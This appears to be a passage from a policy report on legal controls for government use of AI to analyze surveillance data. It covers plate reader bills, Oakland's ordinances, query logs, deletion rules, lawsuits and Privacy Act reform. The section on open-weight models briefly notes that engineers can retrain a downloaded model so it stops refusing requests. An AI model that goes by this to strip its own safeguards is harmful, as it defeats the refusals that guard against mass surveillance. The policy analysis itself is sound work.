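This route has already defeated city facial recognition bans and plate reader terms. AI makes it more valuable, because an officer who asks a favor can get a finished profile instead of a stack of records. The ACLU's *Local Automatic License Plate Reader Privacy Model Bill* (2026) would limit what outside agencies could analyze. They could not have standing access to a city's plate records. They would have to request data from one camera, or from an area of at most one square mile, covering no more than 48 hours, and promise not to share it unless the law required it. A detective could still look for a known plate on a known date, but no outside agency could run a model on the whole city's records.

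A company could also keep its records and sell only conclusions drawn from them. The House bill would bar police from paying for location information. That ban should cover a list of the phones at a rally, but whether it would cover a score for how likely someone is to attend the next rally is much less clear.

### Facts inferred from data already held

In this case the agency may not need new data, software or a partner, so most of the triggers may never occur. ODNI's policy accounts for re-identification when an agency classifies a dataset, but it makes later controls on data mining optional.

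Oakland's ban on predictive policing comes closest to a rule on inference. It forbids the city from using algorithms that draw on "preexisting data" to predict where crime will happen or which people are "likely to be connected to a crime". Police could not ask a model which residents will probably commit burglaries, but the ban would not stop them from asking who will probably attend a protest, because that is not a crime. Any limit on that question would have to come from the use policy for each source of data, and those policies do not cover the exempt records system. Oakland's ban on biometric surveillance also covers software that infers emotions, associations or activities from someone's face, voice or movements.

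Among the contract terms, only the seller's restriction applies directly to AI analysis. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans covers what a customer does with Claude, wherever the data came from. But the seller may be unable to see violations, as the Pentagon's use of Claude Gov showed.

### Why open-weight models remove the seller's veto

A company that runs a model on its own computers can block a request or close a customer's account. A developer can do neither with an open-weight model that an agency downloads and runs on its own machines. It does not receive the prompts and cannot withdraw the model. Some developers attach a license that forbids certain uses, but they would have to discover a breach without access to the system. Engineers can also retrain a downloaded model so that it stops refusing requests.

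The model is also free, so there may be no sale contract to add a clause to. An approval ordinance can still apply. Oakland's, for example, covers technology a department gets for free. The federal government has no equivalent.

Agencies may give up little by choosing open-weight models. In Wen and Li's interview experiments, two of the five setups that identified people best used open-weight models, though this is evidence about only one task.

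The agency still needs powerful chips and people who can run the model, and a model cut off from the internet may identify people less reliably. A company's refusal can also draw public attention to a request that would otherwise have stayed private. But a refusal no longer keeps an agency from doing this kind of analysis, so a limit on AI surveillance has to bind the agency itself.

### Tying the trigger to use

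The most direct fix is a rule that applies whenever an agency analyzes data about people, however it got the data and the software. The ACLU's plate reader bill works this way, barring a city from using a plate reader system "or the data therefrom" except for listed purposes, such as finding a stolen car or a missing person. It would apply whether the city used Copilot, an open-weight model or a clerk with a spreadsheet to analyze the data. The Policing Project's *Authorized Databases and Police Technology (ADAPT) Act*, a working draft that builds on the ACLU's approval bill, similarly extends regulation beyond police technology to police databases.

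Oakland's rule on new purposes is a version of this control that is already law, and the Space Force requires advance approval for searches of its most sensitive commercial data. No public record shows how often either requirement has stopped a search.

Drafting is the main difficulty. The ACLU's approval bill covers any software "capable of" analyzing information about an identifiable person. That closes the gap Seattle left, but it also covers spreadsheets. The bill exempts routine office hardware and internal email systems but not office software in general, so a council that adopted this wording literally would have to hold a hearing on Excel. A better trigger would be the act of using software to identify, locate or profile people from surveillance records or bought data, though this is a suggestion that no city has tried. Police could still dispute what counts as use, as New Orleans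 police did when they said that sending a photo to Project NOLA was not a "use" of facial recognition.

Approval before each search would also take up officers' time. Approving categories of use in advance would take less, and an emergency exception would let officers search for a missing child first and report it afterwards. Intelligence agencies would object that they often cannot name a purpose until they see a pattern. Congress could respond by exempting searches confined to foreigners abroad, but that would be hard to apply to a feed of phone data when nobody knows the owners' nationality. A wider exemption would free the agencies with the most data from the approval requirement.

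### Fresh approval for new capabilities

Seattle already requires this for material changes, and some newer rules, such as Anchorage's, name AI explicitly, which avoids the argument over a product's main purpose. Pflugerville, the Texas city that canceled its Flock contract, tightened its oversight of AI, surveillance tools and data sharing in October (Leh, 2026, *Pflugerville City Council passes SAFE Act to regulate AI, surveillance*).

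*Portland Police Use of Microsoft Copilot Under Review* (McNamara, 2026) describes a proposal, on the Portland council's agenda for December 2, to pause the purchase or implementation of "new or expanded AI" until the end of 2027. Existing AI contracts could run to the end of their terms. Cybersecurity tools and basic functions that cannot be separated from existing software, such as spam filtering, would be exempt. The pause should cover an update or an extension of Copilot to the police, though this is an inference from the article's summary. It could end early once Portland's new privacy office is working and the council has passed AI legislation. The office still lacks the official who would review technology contracts.

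The main drawback of reviewing every new capability is the staff time it takes. Seattle's privacy office handled 104 technologies in one quarter, and vendors change their products far more often than cities renew contracts. Police can fairly object that they would go without useful improvements, such as better search of their own case files, while a council waits for a report. They could also face security risks if a patch arrives with an unapproved feature. Seattle's answer is to install the patch and leave the feature unused, which works best if the feature can be switched off.

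A contract could make that possible by requiring the vendor to announce AI features in advance and deliver them switched off. Cities have learned from Flock's sharing settings that defaults matter, but none of the contracts described earlier has this term for AI.

### Query logs that an outside body reads

A log of each search would let a reviewer see what an agency did with its data, including any inferences it drew. For a language model, the log would have to contain the full prompt, the dataset and the number of people whose records the model examined. The number of people matters because one prompt can cover a million people but would count as a single search.

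San Jose's privacy office comes close to this, but it is part of the city government. The most effective outside readers so far have been reporters and residents.

Mountain View's data appeared in about 600,000 outside searches in a year. At 30 seconds each, a reviewer would need 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of work, to read them all. A random sample of 300 would take two and a half hours, and if 1% of searches were improper, it would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 60 of the 600,000 were improper, the chance would be about 3%. Sampling can therefore detect misuse that is common in a department but will usually miss one officer stalking a former partner. To catch that officer, reviewers would need automatic flags, such as for repeated searches for the same plate.

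Reviewers would also need access to case files, because the reason an officer enters can be vague or false. The most serious objection is that logs reveal whom the police or spies are investigating. A reviewer with a security clearance who publishes only totals and violations would reduce that risk, but the logs would still be a valuable target for hackers, and the public would have to trust the reviewer.

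### Deleting data, and what AI made from it

AI cannot analyze records that an agency has deleted. Flock usually keeps plate reader records for 30 days. The ACLU's bill would require deletion after 48 hours, with exceptions for evidence, tolls, warrants and sworn requests. An AI model can use 30 days of records to work out where a driver usually goes on Sunday mornings, but it cannot do this with 48 hours of records because those cover at most one Sunday.

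AI complicates deletion because a profile can outlast the records behind it. An agency might erase a month of license plate records but keep an AI-written paragraph on each driver. The ACLU's approval bill requires a city to destroy illegally collected data and anything "derived therefrom", after giving a defendant a copy of whatever might help the defense. This rule covers only illegally collected data, so a city could keep a profile made from lawful records. To cover AI analysis, a deletion rule would have to set the same deadline for the records and any summary or score made from them.

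Victims sometimes report crimes weeks later, and by then police would have deleted the records. Detectives would lose some leads, although Oakland's experience suggests fewer than police fear, since most of the successful searches it disclosed came within 48 hours. An intelligence agency would lose more, because after an attack it wants to trace the attacker's contacts back for months. Deletion also does little about commercial data without a purchase ban, because the broker keeps its own copy and the agency can buy the same month's data again.

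### Private lawsuits

A right to sue lets someone other than the agency enforce the rules. Oakland lets people recover at least $1,000, or $100 for each day of violation if that is more, when the city accesses or uses information about them in breach of its ordinance. San Diego has the same minimum, but the city has a defense if it corrects the violation within 30 days of a written claim, and a winning plaintiff can recover no more than $15,000 in lawyers' fees. Few lawyers would take a complicated surveillance case on those terms. The ACLU's approval bill offers no damages, but it lets people ask a court to suppress evidence and makes a knowing violation a misdemeanor, with a fine of up to $2,500 for each use.

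Secure Justice has used this right to sue Oakland and San Francisco, and privacy advocates have used it to sue San Diego. Those cases mostly concern missing reports, late policies and visible equipment, which outsiders can discover, but an individual will rarely know that an AI model analyzed their records. Fixing this depends on logs, or on a duty to notify people, which none of these ordinances contains.

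Damages could also be out of proportion to the harm. If an officer ran one unapproved analysis on the records of 10,000 drivers and all of them sued, Oakland's minimum damages would total $10 million, which taxpayers would pay. Cities might respond by refusing to pass such ordinances. A limit on total damages per incident would address this problem better than San Diego's cap on fees, which also discourages small cases. Plaintiffs in national security cases face a further barrier. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted, or was about to intercept, their communications.

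### Treating inferences as data

A rule can give an inferred fact the same protection as a recorded one. The ACLU's plate reader bill defines plate data to include anything "derived, or inferred" from the system, so a city that had to delete a driver's records would also have to delete a model's conclusion that the driver attends a mosque. Oakland requires impact reports to describe the scores, the algorithm and any "additional information derived" from a tool, so the council learns about inferences, but this requirement doesn't forbid them.

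A broad reading of such a rule would cover ordinary police work. A detective who sees the same car outside three burgled houses infers something from plate data, and no law can make the detective forget it. The rule is more workable if it covers only conclusions that software draws about listed subjects, such as religion, politics, health, immigration status and associations. It should apply whether or not the conclusion is correct, because a model's extremist label harms a person more when it is wrong.

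The rule would still make some useful work harder. Police looking for a missing man might want a model to infer from his purchases that he has dementia, and counterterrorism officers have to infer who people associate with. A warrant or emergency exception would cover the search for the missing man and investigations of known suspects. It would not allow officers to sort a whole population by its politics, which the rule is meant to prevent. There is no record yet of how such a rule works in practice.

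### A revised Privacy Act

The Privacy Act of 1974 is the main federal law on the files that agencies keep about people. It requires agencies to publish notices describing their record systems, limits how they disclose the records, and lets people ask to see and correct their own. It protects citizens and permanent residents but does not apply to state or local police.

Most of the Privacy Act's duties apply only to a "system of records", which means records that an agency retrieves by a person's name or another identifier assigned to that person. This definition suited filing cabinets, but an analyst who asks a model for everyone who attended two rallies retrieves records by place and time, so the agency could argue that the data never became a system of records. If a contractor keeps the data and the agency only sends questions, the agency could argue that it has no records. Both arguments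 are inferences from the definition, and a court might reject them, especially once the agency starts files on the people the model identifies.

A stronger provision bars agencies from keeping records of how people exercise First Amendment rights, such as by attending a protest, unless a statute or the person allows it or the records are relevant to an authorized law enforcement activity. The law enforcement exception is broad, and officials initially decide whether it applies. Agencies can also disclose records for any "routine use" they have announced, and the CIA and criminal law enforcement agencies can exempt their systems from many of the act's requirements.

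Bloch-Wehba (2026), in *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3*, argues that the act urgently needs wider coverage and independent oversight. To deal with AI analysis, the act would have to cover personal data an agency holds, rents access to or infers, however an analyst searches it. Independent oversight would mean a body outside the agency that can inspect the data and the queries. Sherman wants Congress to take the smaller step of requiring federal law enforcement agencies to disclose what data they buy and how they use it, as the intelligence agencies have begun to do.

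Norwegian and Dutch overseers have shown that such a body can publish findings against an intelligence service, though they did so after the services had the data. American agencies would first have to find out what data they hold.

The exemptions would be the hardest part to change. Keeping them would leave the agencies with the most sensitive data largely outside the revised act, but removing them would let a foreign agent or a drug trafficker ask for his own file. Congress could instead let agencies refuse to show people their records but require them to open the same records to cleared inspectors. Agencies would also lose some useful matching, such as comparing benefit rolls with death records to find fraud, unless the act specifically allowed it. Congress would have to approve each addition to the list of permitted uses, which would be slower than the present system, in which an agency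 can add a routine use by publishing a notice.
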